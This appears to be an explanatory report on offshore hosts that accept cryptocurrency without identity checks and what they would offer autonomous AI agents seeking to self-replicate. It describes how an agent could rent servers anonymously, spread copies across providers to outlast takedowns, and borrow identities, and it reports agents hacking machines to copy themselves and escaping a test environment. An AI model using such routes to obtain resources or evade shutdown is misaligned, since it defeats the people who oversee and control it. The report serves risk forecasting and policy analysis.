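# Offshore server hosts that take cryptocurrency and skip identity checks, and their worth to autonomous AI agents

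## What these hosts are and why they matter to forecasts about AI agents

A hosting company rents out computers that are always connected to the internet. Customers use them for websites, email, game servers and other programs that have to keep running when the customer's own computer is off. Most hosting companies take payment by bank card and ask who is paying. A smaller group accepts cryptocurrency, asks for little more than an email address and often advertises a location far from the courts of the customer's home country. Its customers include journalists, hobbyists and criminals.

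People who forecast AI behaviour have a different reason to be interested in it. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes actions toward a goal, such as running code or sending payments, with little human direction. It has no passport or bank account, but it can control a cryptocurrency wallet. Some forecasts describe autonomous replication, in which an agent obtains resources, copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running without human help. The security lab Palisade Research notes in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR all treat self-replication as a key capability in scenarios where humans lose control of AI. Every copy needs a machine to run on, and sellers that never ask for a name look like the easiest source.

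### What the customer rents and what the seller asks

The cheapest product is usually a virtual private server (VPS), a rented share of a physical machine that works like a separate computer. Software on the physical machine divides its processor time, memory and disk among many customers. Each customer gets their own operating system and can install almost anything on it. When Dutch police seized dozens of physical servers from a host named Virtualine, hundreds of virtual ones went offline, as Cybernews reported in *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. A dedicated server, which costs more, is a whole physical machine rented to one customer. A GPU server contains graphics processing units, chips that do thousands of simple calculations in parallel. Large AI models normally run on these chips, which an ordinary VPS lacks.

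A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a seller's verification of a customer's legal identity, usually by document, bank card or phone. For a more thorough check, a guide for internet providers by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners suggests proof of identity, a one-cent bank transfer and a code that the customer must send back. Most people who rent a server never notice the check because their bank did it when it issued their card. Paying in cryptocurrency avoids the bank's check. BitLaunch, a host that sells servers for cryptocurrency and publishes a comparison of its competitors, describes one company where customers who pay by card or PayPal must confirm their full name and address, while those who pay in cryptocurrency don't have to add any details. That company can still keep records on customers whose identity it hasn't checked. It advertises complete privacy, but its privacy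 policy lets it record customers' internet addresses, operating systems and clicks and share them with outside vendors.

"Offshore" is a looser term. It describes a hosting company that is registered, or keeps its servers, in a country chosen to be away from the laws that govern the customer or complainant. The company and its servers can be in different countries, so people who take "offshore" to mean the location of the hardware will often be wrong. One host is registered in the Seychelles but has its operational headquarters in The Hague. Another, Virtualine, promised customers that it would ignore the police, but the Dutch police seized its servers from a data centre in Limburg.

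### Four kinds of seller

A mainstream cloud that accepts some cryptocurrency still promises reliable machines in large numbers, forbids crime, and acts on abuse reports, which are complaints to a host or network owner that someone is misusing one of its addresses. It can also still ask who the customer is, at sign-up or later. Some hosts that advertise anonymity do this too. BitLaunch compared 13 companies that market themselves as private or anonymous, and reported that three require identity verification at or after sign-up and a fourth asks for a full name and address. BitLaunch is an interested party that gave itself the top score, and it did not rent servers from all the others. Its count is still a reason not to take the advertising at face value.

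A privacy host collects little customer data but forbids crime and answers valid legal orders. BitLaunch presents itself as one. It asks for a password and an email address, which may be temporary, and accepts payment only in cryptocurrency. It suspends customers who break its terms and keeps their remaining balance. Some companies in this part of the market openly ignore certain complaints, such as American copyright notices, but still remove other material. Privacy hosts offer discretion about who their customers are, but a customer can still lose a server over a complaint the host acts on.

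Resellers with anonymous billing are easy to mistake for privacy hosts, and one company can be both. A reseller rents out machines that belong to another company. BitLaunch runs some of its own hardware and also resells servers from DigitalOcean, Vultr and Linode, three mainstream clouds with more than 27 data centre locations between them. The customer pays BitLaunch in cryptocurrency, and BitLaunch withholds the customer's identity from the cloud company. BitLaunch notes that the cloud company's acceptable-use rules still apply. The cloud company is the upstream provider, meaning the company whose machines, addresses or network a host resells or depends on. It may not know who the customer is, but it can switch off the machine.

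A bulletproof host knowingly rents servers to criminals and ignores or obstructs complaints. Virtualine is the most recent example. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026), in *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*, quotes a forum post in which the company allowed all illegal activity, including phishing and the abuse of stolen card data, except child abuse material and terrorism. One of its slogans boasted of how much abuse it had ignored. In March 2026 it advertised a "protection plan" under which it would respond to a police request by moving the customer's server to an unconnected shell company and switching it back on.

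The company did not enforce its prohibitions or keep its promises. According to the Department of Justice, it knowingly hosted a forum that traded in sexual images of minors and kept hosting it after notices from police in Germany, Canada and Australia. It had promised customers complete anonymity, but Cybernews reports that investigators obtained data on more than 3,000 of them. It is unclear how much those records reveal, because such hosts rarely ask for real names.

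Bulletproof hosts differ from the other sellers because they intend to serve criminals. Plenty of ordinary hosts have criminals among their customers, and the Dutch police use "bad hosting" for companies that help crime unwittingly. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* blurs this distinction by describing some bulletproof hosts as legitimate, because people in heavily censored countries need a host that resists pressure. Those people do need such a host, but one that serves them and turns criminals away is a privacy host.

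These hosts do have legitimate customers, though nobody seems to have counted them independently. Dissidents and journalists publish on servers that a hostile government cannot trace to them through a card payment. People without a bank account cannot pay most hosts, and BitLaunch, which has an interest in the figure, says that 70 percent of the population of middle Africa has no bank account. Others run a private VPN, or an exit node for Tor, a volunteer network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The exit node is the last machine on the route, so complaints about strangers' traffic go to its address, and its operator may prefer to stay anonymous. BitLaunch says that most of its market is for more ordinary uses, such as websites, storage, email and game servers. That is probably true, and it matters for policy because a rule aimed at AI agents would affect all these customers first.

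### The chain an agent would have to close

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit account of how an agent could support itself. The agent would have to get money, obtain a server, copy itself and persist. *RepliBench*, a test suite from Britain's AI Security Institute, divides the problem in nearly the same way but adds the theft of the model.

Money comes first because servers bill by the hour or the month. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as a sum:

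expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + failed attempts

Inference is the cost of running the model, and cloud is the rent for servers and storage. The evidence on revenue is thin. Someone gave an agent called Terminal of Truths a wallet that held a joke currency, and its promotion raised the value of the holding above $1 million, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025). Few agents could repeat that. Qu and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. That would leave $32 for the server and everything else. This only illustrates how small the margin can be, because the two figures describe different systems and the $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post.

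These hosts supply the server an agent runs on. Qu and colleagues expect agents to depend on sellers that take cryptocurrency, because banks deal with natural persons and a wallet only needs a key. Payment is becoming easy to automate. The open standard x402 already lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. But if an agent runs on one host or behind one account, shutting down that host or account stops it, however much money is in its wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, makes the same objection to companies that sell wallets as a source of autonomy, because a wallet automates payment but the operator of the model or the server can still turn the agent off.

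To make a copy, the agent rents a second machine, sends its files over and starts the program there. In Qu and colleagues' model, a lineage of agents survives as long as new copies come online faster than other people take old ones down. The host affects both rates by how quickly it accepts orders and acts on complaints. This suggests that a missing identity check helps an agent more on its second order than on its first. A host that knows only a customer's email address may have to accept someone it banned the day before, whom it could refuse if it knew their legal name.

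The formula assumes a steady rate of takedowns, but the Virtualine seizure removed hundreds of servers at once. An agent with all its copies at one host could stay ahead of takedowns for months and then lose every copy in a day. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread its copies over several providers and countries, and that central control therefore "affects prevalence, not existence". That may be right, but forecasters mostly want to know how prevalent such agents will be. Qu and colleagues also concede that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote in April 2026, and that there was limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods.

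### Where the model runs

How much a host can offer an agent depends on whether the agent runs its own model. An API-dependent agent runs its program on a rented server, but its model runs at an AI company that can cut it off. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another. If an agent is built on Anthropic's Claude, for example, the rented server holds some code, a memory file and the key to a wallet, while every decision comes from Anthropic's computers. A small virtual private server (VPS) is enough for this. If Anthropic closes the account, the server keeps running, but the agent has no model to make its decisions.

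A self-hosting agent runs its own copy of the model on machines it rents. It needs an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, also called parameters) anyone can download and run. Palisade Research has demonstrated the copying step with three versions of Qwen, an open-weight model family. The smallest version tested has 27 billion parameters. Each version broke into a vulnerable server and installed the weights, the software that runs them and the agent program, and the copy then did the same to another machine. One run passed through Canada, the United States, Finland and India, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. The targets had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which machines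 to attack. The agents also broke into computers instead of renting them, so the experiment is good evidence about copying but provides little evidence about the hosting market.

Definitions of replication differ in the same way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a replica to include the model weights, which rules out an agent built on Claude, however many servers it rents. Qu and colleagues count any new instance that can earn money and reproduce independently, even if it pays an AI company for access to a model. A forecast of "thousands of replicating agents" could therefore mean thousands of complete models or thousands of small programs that all depend on one AI company.

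In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional calls those agents rogue but not sovereign, because they acted on other people's computers while their weights stayed on OpenAI's, where staff could have shut them down. Anonymous hosting would not have changed that. If an agent hosts its own model, however, no AI company can shut it down, and the host and its upstream provider become the main outside control. But the agent must then find and pay for the hardware that runs the model, a cost Hyperdimensional regards as the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI.

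Some agents will buy access to open-weight models from companies that run them, and some sellers of model access take cryptocurrency. Such an agent still depends on an API, but if one supplier bans it, it can move to another that runs the same model. An agent tied to Claude would have to change models, and so become a different agent.

*Automaton*, an open-source project that promises an AI able to earn its own existence, complains in its introduction that the most intelligent system ever built "cannot buy a $5 server", and presents this inability to pay for a computer as what holds such an AI back. COAI Research's *Position*, a critical analysis, treats the project as a step toward the gradual disempowerment of humans. A host that accepts cryptocurrency and skips the identity check removes the obstacle to buying a five-dollar server. That may be all the hardware an API-dependent agent needs,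 but a self-hosting agent needs far more. Does skipping the identity check give agents meaningful capacity, or only a small server?

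## How a server is rented without an identity check

Cloudzy, a host with headquarters in Dubai, asks new customers for a working email address and a successful payment, but no documents or phone number, according to its sales page, *Anonymous VPS Hosting*. An AI agent with an email account and a funded wallet could meet both requirements. Anonymous customers rent the same machines as Cloudzy's other customers, and only the ordering process differs.

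### Two orders side by side

To open an account with a mainstream cloud provider, a customer usually gives a name, a billing address, an email address and a phone number, and the provider sends codes to the last two. When the AI Security Institute built an imitation of the Amazon Web Services sign-up to test AI agents, it included confirmation by email and text message. A phone number is a mild identity check because many countries require an identity document to buy a SIM card. Cloudzy relies on the email address alone. A customer who loses the email account also loses the server, because the company has no identity against which to check a recovery request.

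Large sellers next run each order through fraud-screening software that looks for signs of a stolen card, such as a card from one country and an internet address in another, or many accounts opened from one device. If an order looks suspicious, an employee reviews it or the seller asks for documents. Sellers keep their scoring rules secret, so outsiders know little about how often this happens. Sellers also tend to set a low limit on how many machines new customers can run, and raise it after they have paid a few bills. Cloudzy says it does not analyse where incoming coins came from. It suspends servers after credible abuse complaints, so it judges customers mainly by what they do after they get a server.

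The two sellers also collect payment at different times. A mainstream cloud normally keeps a card on file and charges it at the end of the month for whatever the customer used. It is in effect lending the customer a month of computing, so it wants to know who owes the money. A no-check host issues an invoice with a cryptocurrency address and delivers the server once the payment has arrived. If the customer stops paying, the host switches off the server and loses almost nothing.

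Both kinds of seller usually deliver within minutes, because software sets up the machine. Cloudzy advertises 60 seconds, although the sample order on its page waits eight minutes for the Bitcoin network to confirm the payment. Cherry Servers' *How to Buy a VPS with Crypto* (2025), which compares seven hosts including Cherry Servers itself, lists waits of up to two hours at two of the others. Such waits would matter little to an agent. In Cloudzy's sample, a program places the order with a single command, and no step requires a person.

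The comparison also gives a rough idea of how common such orders are. Cherry Servers reports that three of the other hosts normally require no identity check from customers who pay in cryptocurrency. It reports that two more mention no such check, though they may still make one, and it does not address the question for a large American cloud. Cherry Servers also ranked itself first, and at least one entry conflicts with the host's own terms. Cherry Servers describes cryptocurrency refunds as generally unavailable at Cloudzy, but Cloudzy promises a full refund within 14 days.

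### Why card payments bring identity checks

Suppose a thief rents a server with a stolen card number. A few weeks later the cardholder notices the charge and complains to their bank, which refunds them and reclaims the money from the host's bank. The host's bank then takes it from the host, usually with a fee. This reversal is called a chargeback. By then the host has supplied weeks of computing that it cannot take back. The thief may also have used the server to send spam, which gets the host's internet addresses onto blocklists, shared lists of addresses whose traffic other networks reject.

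Chargebacks are especially costly for sellers of cheap products. Suppose a hypothetical host charges $10 for a server that costs $8 to provide. If the payment is reversed with a $15 fee, the host loses $23, the profit on about a dozen undisputed orders. Card networks also track the share of a merchant's payments that customers dispute, and a merchant with too many disputes can face fines or lose the ability to take cards.

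An identity check reduces this risk because a thief who has someone's card number rarely has that person's passport. The host mainly wants to know whether the customer owns the card. It also learns who the customer is, and that information can later help the police or help the host keep out someone it has banned.

Anyone with a pair of cryptographic keys can hold and send cryptocurrency, as Marino and Juels (2026) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. No bank stands between the two parties, and nobody can reverse a transfer once the network has recorded it. The companies that issue stablecoins such as Tether, which Cloudzy accepts, can freeze coins at a given address and have done so, so the paper's claim that nobody can ever freeze an account is too strong. But issuers usually do this for the police or a court, and an unhappy customer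 cannot trigger a freeze by calling a bank.

Cherry Servers, which is based in Lithuania, verifies identity only when a customer pays by credit card. Customers who pay with cryptocurrency rent the same servers under the same laws. If the check were mainly meant to keep criminals off the network, the company would have to check cryptocurrency customers too. It also lists freedom from chargebacks as an advantage of cryptocurrency.

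Even when customers prepay, a large cloud has to protect the reputation of its IP addresses and obey sanctions law, so it can accept cryptocurrency and still screen accounts as before. The hosts that drop the identity check are mostly those that used it mainly to prevent payment fraud, or those that sell privacy as a feature.

### The checks that remain

A host that advertises anonymity may still ask for documents, at sign-up or later, as BitLaunch's comparison showed. A complaint or a sudden change in traffic can prompt a request after the customer has paid. Several hosts in Cherry Servers' comparison do not refund cryptocurrency, so a customer who fails to answer can lose the balance along with the server. An agent without a legal identity cannot answer truthfully. Because these requests are irregular, an agent could run several servers for months without receiving a request, then quickly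 lose one when a request arrives.

Many hosts take cryptocurrency through a separate payment processor, which issues the invoice, receives the coins and credits the host. The processor can refuse coins that it associates with crime or hold a payment while it asks questions, so a customer may face a check that the host didn't choose to make. Cherry Servers uses CoinGate to process all its cryptocurrency payments and says it is shifting toward coins that comply with European regulation, especially stablecoins. Marino and Juels note that governments concentrate their identity rules on payment processors and on exchanges, where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and that some exchanges enforce those rules poorly.

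Tracing payments through the public ledger is slower. Every payment in a currency such as Bitcoin leaves a permanent record of the amount and the two addresses, but not of any names. OFSI (2026), the British office that enforces financial sanctions, says that UK agencies follow these records to identify and disrupt criminals. *Cryptomus* (2026), a profile by the ledger-analysis company TRM Labs, describes a Canadian ransomware victim who paid about $122,000 in December 2025. TRM's analysts followed the proceeds to deposits at several services.

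A payment trail like this usually becomes useful when it reaches a company that knows its customer's name. If an agent earned its coins itself and never used such a company, the trail might never lead to a name. It could still show investigators which other invoices the same wallet had paid, and therefore which other hosts to contact. For an agent with copies at several hosts, that may be a greater danger than being identified. But the ledger can't stop the agent by itself, because someone still has to notice the agent and then persuade each host to act.

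### What happened when Cryptomus began to check

An American host in Cherry Servers' comparison took all its cryptocurrency payments through Cryptomus, a payment processor for online businesses. Cryptomus opened in 2022 without mandatory identity checks, introduced them in 2025, and has since faced action from two governments.

The company is Canadian on paper, but DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, describes it as having a single owner from Uzbekistan, no employees or premises in Canada, and a mailing address in Vancouver. Its ownership has been hard to determine. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, says its 2024 investigation found that the parent company's sole shareholder was a 25-year-old Ukrainian woman.

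Cryptomus made identity checks mandatory in February 2025. Its monthly volume fell 44 percent, from about $153 million in January to $86 million in March, according to TRM Labs' *Russia-linked Payment Processor Cryptomus Likely Behind Launch of Parallel Service Heleket*. TRM thinks the checks probably contributed to the fall, which fits the timing. Some people who left may have simply disliked handing over documents, and a few large merchants could account for much of the volume, so the drop doesn't show how many customers had something to hide. The checks applied to Cryptomus's own account holders, including merchants, and did not necessarily affect someone who only paid a host's invoice.

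A second processor, Heleket, appeared just as the checks began. TRM Labs assesses with high confidence that Cryptomus or its controllers created it to keep serving customers without checks. The two charge the same 0.4 percent fee and use the same unusual phrases on their websites. They appear to share staff, and one forum user reported logging in to Heleket with a Cryptomus password. An administrator at Cryptomus acknowledged "certain agreements" between the two companies but described the companies as distinct. Heleket, which is registered in Georgia, has a written policy requiring identity documents, but TRM found that customers could transact without them. A published policy that requires or waives identity checks is therefore weak evidence of what a host or processor does.

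TRM says it cannot estimate how many customers moved. It also gives inconsistent figures for Heleket, reporting nearly $1 billion in total since early 2025 but a steady $200 million a month, which would exceed $2 billion within a year. In late 2025 Heleket handled about 30 percent of the two services' combined volume but about 45 percent of the money TRM identified as illicit, so its identified illicit share was nearly twice that of Cryptomus. Customers with the most to lose from an identity check seem to have been more likely to move. Even so, TRM identified only 0.6 percent of Heleket's incoming money in 2025 as illicit. The true share is probably higher, since analysts only count what they can attribute, but most people who use a service without checks may be doing nothing criminal.

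Canada's financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, fined Cryptomus C$176,960,190 on 16 October 2025 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The penalty was the largest in the agency's history and rested on 2,593 instances of non-compliance. Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Firm Cryptomus Fined Record $126 Million by Canada Agency* (2025) describes thousands of failures to report suspicious transactions in a single month. Cryptomus appealed and kept operating. Krebs presents Heleket as the company's response to the fine, but TRM dates Heleket's first funding to 16 January 2025, nine months earlier. Heleket fits better as a response to the identity checks Cryptomus was about to introduce, which TRM thinks it introduced because the regulator had already contacted it.

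The United Kingdom went further on 8 October 2026 and placed Cryptomus on its Russia sanctions list. The order freezes any assets the company has in Britain and forbids British people and companies to deal with it. According to Computer Crime Research Center's *UK Sanctions Cryptomus and Three Payment Platforms Over Russia-Linked Crypto Flows* (2026), the official notice also cites activity through Heleket. Richard Sanders, an investigator who had traced the company's payments, argued on LinkedIn that the sanctions mattered more than Canada's uncollectible penalty because "a fine doesn't stop a cryptocurrency payment processor from processing payments." On the day of the listing, a Cryptomus support bot told Krebs that the platform could not process transactions. A Heleket agent denied any affiliation.

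A single answer from a bot is weak evidence that the sanctions have closed the business, and it is too early to know what Heleket will do. But if a host relied only on Cryptomus, its customers could immediately lose the ability to renew in cryptocurrency until the host signed up with another processor. An agent could then lose its server even though it had enough cryptocurrency to renew and had never been asked for a name.

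### Tests of AI models on identity checks

In April 2025 the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a test suite for the skills needed for autonomous replication. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Agents had to buy computing power, send a bitcoin payment and copy themselves across a network. The researchers simulated outside services such as clouds and payment processors where they could. The best of the seven models tested scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9.

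Those scores use a generous measure, pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

and a model reaches 50 percent with a *p* of just under 7 percent, or about one success in fifteen attempts. Some of the models did much better than this on some tasks. Still, the measure assumes that failure costs nothing. A real seller that receives nine bad applications in a row may well block the tenth.

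One task required the agent to pass a simple identity check by producing a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity document. All the models failed. Many tried to draw an identity card with basic graphics software, and the results would not have fooled a person either. The models were good at navigating the websites of cloud sellers, choosing a machine of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency. The AI Security Institute concluded that they would face significant barriers in traditional finance unless a human helped them.

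The result describes models of early 2025. The institute expected scores on the check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since it ran the test. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later compared models on 11 of the 20 evaluations. These 11 cover obtaining model weights and computing power, copying, and persistence. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. Those rates combine all 11 tasks, so they don't show how well any model did on an identity check.

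Newer research has mostly avoided the question. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on five copying tasks, from duplicating a file to placing a copy on a neighbouring machine, and the models completed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. They call buying computing power central to the more dangerous forms of persistence, but left it out because access to money and outside sellers was too complex to simulate. The Palisade experiment of 2026 also involved no sellers or identity checks, though an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* took it as proof that the capability for self-replication exists. There seems to be no published score from 2026 for a current model on an identity check.

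A simulated check also leaves out much of what makes a real one work. Real systems may require a live video, compare the document with an official database, and recognise a face or device from an earlier fraud. A person may review doubtful cases, and the companies that run these systems change their methods when forgers catch up. Passing a simple simulation would therefore be weak evidence of an ability to pass a bank's check. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says more generally that even a perfect RepliBench score would not establish that a model could replicate in the real world.

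The identity task may matter less for the hosts described here, however, because an agent can choose one that doesn't check identity. It then only needs to use a website and send a payment, and models could already do both in simulation in early 2025. An agent's weakness at identity checks protects banks and some mainstream clouds, but it gives little protection where an email address is enough to rent a server, unless the law requires those hosts to ask for more.

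### What the law requires of hosts

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule requiring American sellers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented servers, storage and networks) to verify the identity of foreign customers. The rule was meant to keep foreign attackers from using American clouds against American infrastructure, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use of U.S. Cloud*. Each seller would have needed a written programme for identifying customers, much as banks do, and would have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

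Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) traces the proposal to two presidential orders. The identity checks came from Donald Trump's order of January 2021. The reporting of AI training came from Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Public comments closed in April 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws, collected the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* in March 2025 and lists it as proposed but not final. No final rule appears to have followed by October 2026, and it is unclear whether the department has dropped the idea or left it pending.

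The proposal would have reached part of the no-check market. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* notes that it covered foreign resellers of American services as well as American providers. A company abroad that rents out an American cloud's machines for cryptocurrency would have had to identify its customers. A foreign host with its own hardware would have been harder to reach. Dubai-based Cloudzy, for instance, offers servers in five American locations, and the rule's effect on it would have depended on whether those machines counted as an American company's product. The rule was about foreign customers, but sellers would have had to ask every customer for some information to find out who was foreign, so Americans would have lost some anonymity too.

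The European Union has no general rule that hosting companies must verify their customers' identities. Its Digital Services Act requires hosts to deal with notices of illegal content and online marketplaces to identify their traders, but renting out a server does not make a company a marketplace. The NIS2 directive of 2022 sets security duties for cloud and data-centre companies and requires verification of people who register domain names, but not of people who rent servers. Consistent with this, one large European host in Cherry Servers' comparison normally asks cryptocurrency customers for identification only when they register a domain. Individual member states may require more.

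European law affects these orders mainly through the payment. Since the end of 2024, cryptocurrency companies in the EU have had to attach sender and recipient information to the transfers they handle, so a European processor may know more about a payment than the host does. Since August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has also let authorities in one member state order a host in another to hand over customer data. The host can only provide what it collected, which may be an email address and a list of payments.

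A government can directly require hosts to identify their customers, as India does. Since 2022 its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required companies that rent out virtual private servers to record validated customer names, addresses and phone numbers and keep them for five years. The rule also covered VPN companies, and several large ones removed their servers from India and continued to serve Indian customers from abroad.

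### The argument over mandatory checks

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) makes the best-developed case for identity checks in the cloud. A company that sells a chip has little control over where it goes next, but one that rents it out can see how much the customer uses it and can cut off access. If the provider also knows who the customer is, a government can block particular users without banning a whole country. Heim and Egan would require checks only above a high threshold of computing power, so most customers would never face one. They point to the Biden order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model.

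Such a threshold would miss an agent that rents a small server, or even a few powerful ones. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶. Heim and Egan leave out cloud use that does not involve advanced AI chips, and their argument supports checks on companies that train the largest models. To catch agents, a rule would need to cover ordinary servers too, as the Commerce Department's identity programme would have done.

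Under such a rule, a host could refuse a customer it banned last week because it would know their legal identity, and sellers who shared that information could all refuse the same person. In the model by Qu and colleagues, a lineage of agents survives if it creates copies faster than people remove them. An identity check on every order would slow the copying. It would also link each server to a person whom the host could call and the police could question. The Cryptomus figures suggest that checks can change behaviour quickly, even at a company with little enthusiasm for them.

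Mandatory identity checks would harm many people who have nothing to do with AI, including journalists and dissidents who rely on anonymity. If hosts had to keep copies of passports, thieves could steal them and hostile governments could demand them. People without identity papers would lose access. Sellers would also face costs, and the industry has resisted. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a response to the American proposal, i2Coalition asked for clearer exemptions and for permission to rely on customers' own certifications about the AI models they train. A seller would learn little from a dishonest customer's certification, though this request concerned the reporting of AI training, not the identity check.

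Evasion is a more serious objection to requiring identity checks than expense, because honest customers could bear the costs while agents rent elsewhere. Heim and Egan warn that customers may move to less regulated countries if the United States acts alone, so they recommend international agreement. They also expect some customers to split their work among several sellers to stay below a threshold. Heleket is a small example of how customers could move. When Cryptomus began to ask for documents, Heleket was ready to serve many of the same customers without them, at the same fees. Hosts that skip identity checks could also replace those that adopt them at little expense, since a new host needs only a website, a payment processor and someone else's machines.

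Where a check does apply, a customer can forge an identity or borrow one. Forgery was beyond the models of early 2025, mostly because the images they produced were crude. Image generation has improved since, so it would be unwise to base a policy on that weakness. Borrowing may be easier. An agent could pay a person for the use of their name, or deceive them into lending it. The models tested in RepliBench had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, and persuading someone to open an account may not be much harder.

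A borrowed identity helps the authorities more than an email address would, because it leads them to a person who may know how the agent operates. The agent also has to find another such person after every ban. This is a modest obstacle for an agent that wants two or three servers, but it could be a severe one for an agent that wants thousands, provided that sellers compare records and few hosts remain outside the identity-check rule. A national law could make a country's own companies compare records. Bringing most hosts under the rule depends on countries that have so far gained business by not asking for identification, and on the companies that supply their hosts with machines and IP addresses.

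## Who owns the machines and what they cost

Many hosts that sell servers anonymously rent all their machines from an upstream provider, so their customers also depend on a second company, whose name they may never learn.

### From data centre to customer

A data centre is a building with electricity, cooling and fast network connections. Its owner rents space to hosting companies, which fill it with servers they own or lease. Every server needs an internet (IP) address. Regional registries give out addresses in blocks, mostly to network operators, and record the holder of each block in a public directory called WHOIS. An operator with its own blocks usually runs an autonomous system, a network that the rest of the internet treats as one unit.

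Some of the host's customers are resellers. A reseller with a contract gets a discount and connects its website to the host's ordering system. When someone pays the reseller, its software orders a server from the host, receives an address and a password, and passes them to the customer within minutes. A reseller can also buy at the retail price without a contract. Resellers sometimes sell to other resellers, so the chain can be longer than the final customer would guess, and the host often knows only the company that pays it.

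A company that owns its hardware has to buy servers, rent space and obtain IP addresses in every city where it wants to sell, all before the first customer arrives, while a reseller pays only for machines that its customers have already paid for. When BitLaunch introduced its own servers, it had them only in Amsterdam, although it could resell machines in dozens of data centres. Renting also suits a host that expects complaints, because if its customers send spam, the blocklisted addresses belong to another company and the host can switch suppliers.

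Supply is wide because almost any server on the retail market can be resold anonymously. But the upstream provider's rules still apply. Someone who receives spam can look up the sender's IP address in WHOIS and complain to the upstream provider, which can suspend the server without asking the reseller. BitLaunch cited this kind of dependence as one reason for buying its own hardware, which it said would let it serve countries and customers that other cloud companies could not.

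Reselling also makes it hard to tell how well a customer has spread the risk. Someone who rents from three resellers may have three servers at the same upstream provider, which could remove all of them with one decision. An AI agent that kept copies of itself at several hosts for safety could make the same mistake.

### The records of MaxiDed

The best inside view of this chain comes from MaxiDed, a reseller that police closed in 2018. It was registered in the Caribbean state of Dominica and openly advertised the kinds of abuse it permitted. It had no autonomous system or IP addresses of its own. Dutch and Thai police seized its servers and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator.

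Dutch investigators rebuilt the company's database, which ran from January 2011 to May 2018, and gave researchers access to it. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) checked the records against outside evidence. The records agreed with a wiretap that had run for more than two years, and the purchase prices of over 50 offers agreed with the suppliers' websites. The check on payments was weaker. The researchers could match 17 of the 31 payments in a ten-day sample with the payment company's data, which covered a single wallet.

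MaxiDed turned out to be a marketplace. Besides the company itself, 14 outside merchants offered servers there, and MaxiDed kept a fee of 20 percent on each of their sales. Customers saw only MaxiDed's name. A typical order went as follows:

1. A merchant copied an offer from an ordinary hosting company, often from an auction page, raised the price and marked which of 12 kinds of abuse it would tolerate.
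2. A customer chose the offer and paid MaxiDed in advance.
3. The merchant bought the server from the hosting company, usually without any reseller agreement, and gave the customer access.

MaxiDed handled the customers and their money, while the merchants took on the risk that an upstream provider would ban them. This suited MaxiDed, which itself supplied only 29 of the 14,931 offers that permitted abuse.

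Two merchants listed 89 percent of those offers. Noroozian and colleagues give the two merchants' share of sales as 70 percent in one place and 94 percent in another. The lower figure is probably right, because they also report that five sellers together made 94 percent of the sales. Either way, losing these two merchants would have hurt the marketplace badly. But outsiders could hardly have identified them, because their names were not public.

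The servers came from 394 upstream providers, which Noroozian and colleagues describe as legitimate companies. Fifteen of them hosted half of the abuse-permitting servers that customers bought, and 57 hosted 80 percent. The researchers doubt that pressure on those 15 would have halved the business, because the merchants could have moved to hundreds of alternatives. The two leading merchants shared only five of the 15, which suggests that no single provider was indispensable.

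Most of the upstream providers had little chance of connecting their servers with MaxiDed. The researchers checked WHOIS records for ten servers at each of 22 reputable providers. The records listed the provider's tenant in only 24 percent of cases, and that tenant was never MaxiDed. A provider would have seen scattered complaints about seemingly unrelated customers. It could switch off each server, as many did, without learning that they all came from the same seller.

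### What customers paid and how long their servers lasted

MaxiDed's prices were moderate, although bulletproof hosting has a reputation for being expensive. The median virtual server cost $35 a month if MaxiDed allowed abuse on it and $25 if not, a markup of 40 percent. For dedicated servers, the medians were $146 and $95, a markup of 54 percent. These comparisons don't match servers by hardware, so better machines may explain part of the gap.

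Offers that permitted riskier uses cost much more. The most expensive permitted spoofing, in which attackers forge source addresses to flood a victim with traffic. These offers had a median price of $174, about 3.5 times the $50 for offers that permitted no abuse.

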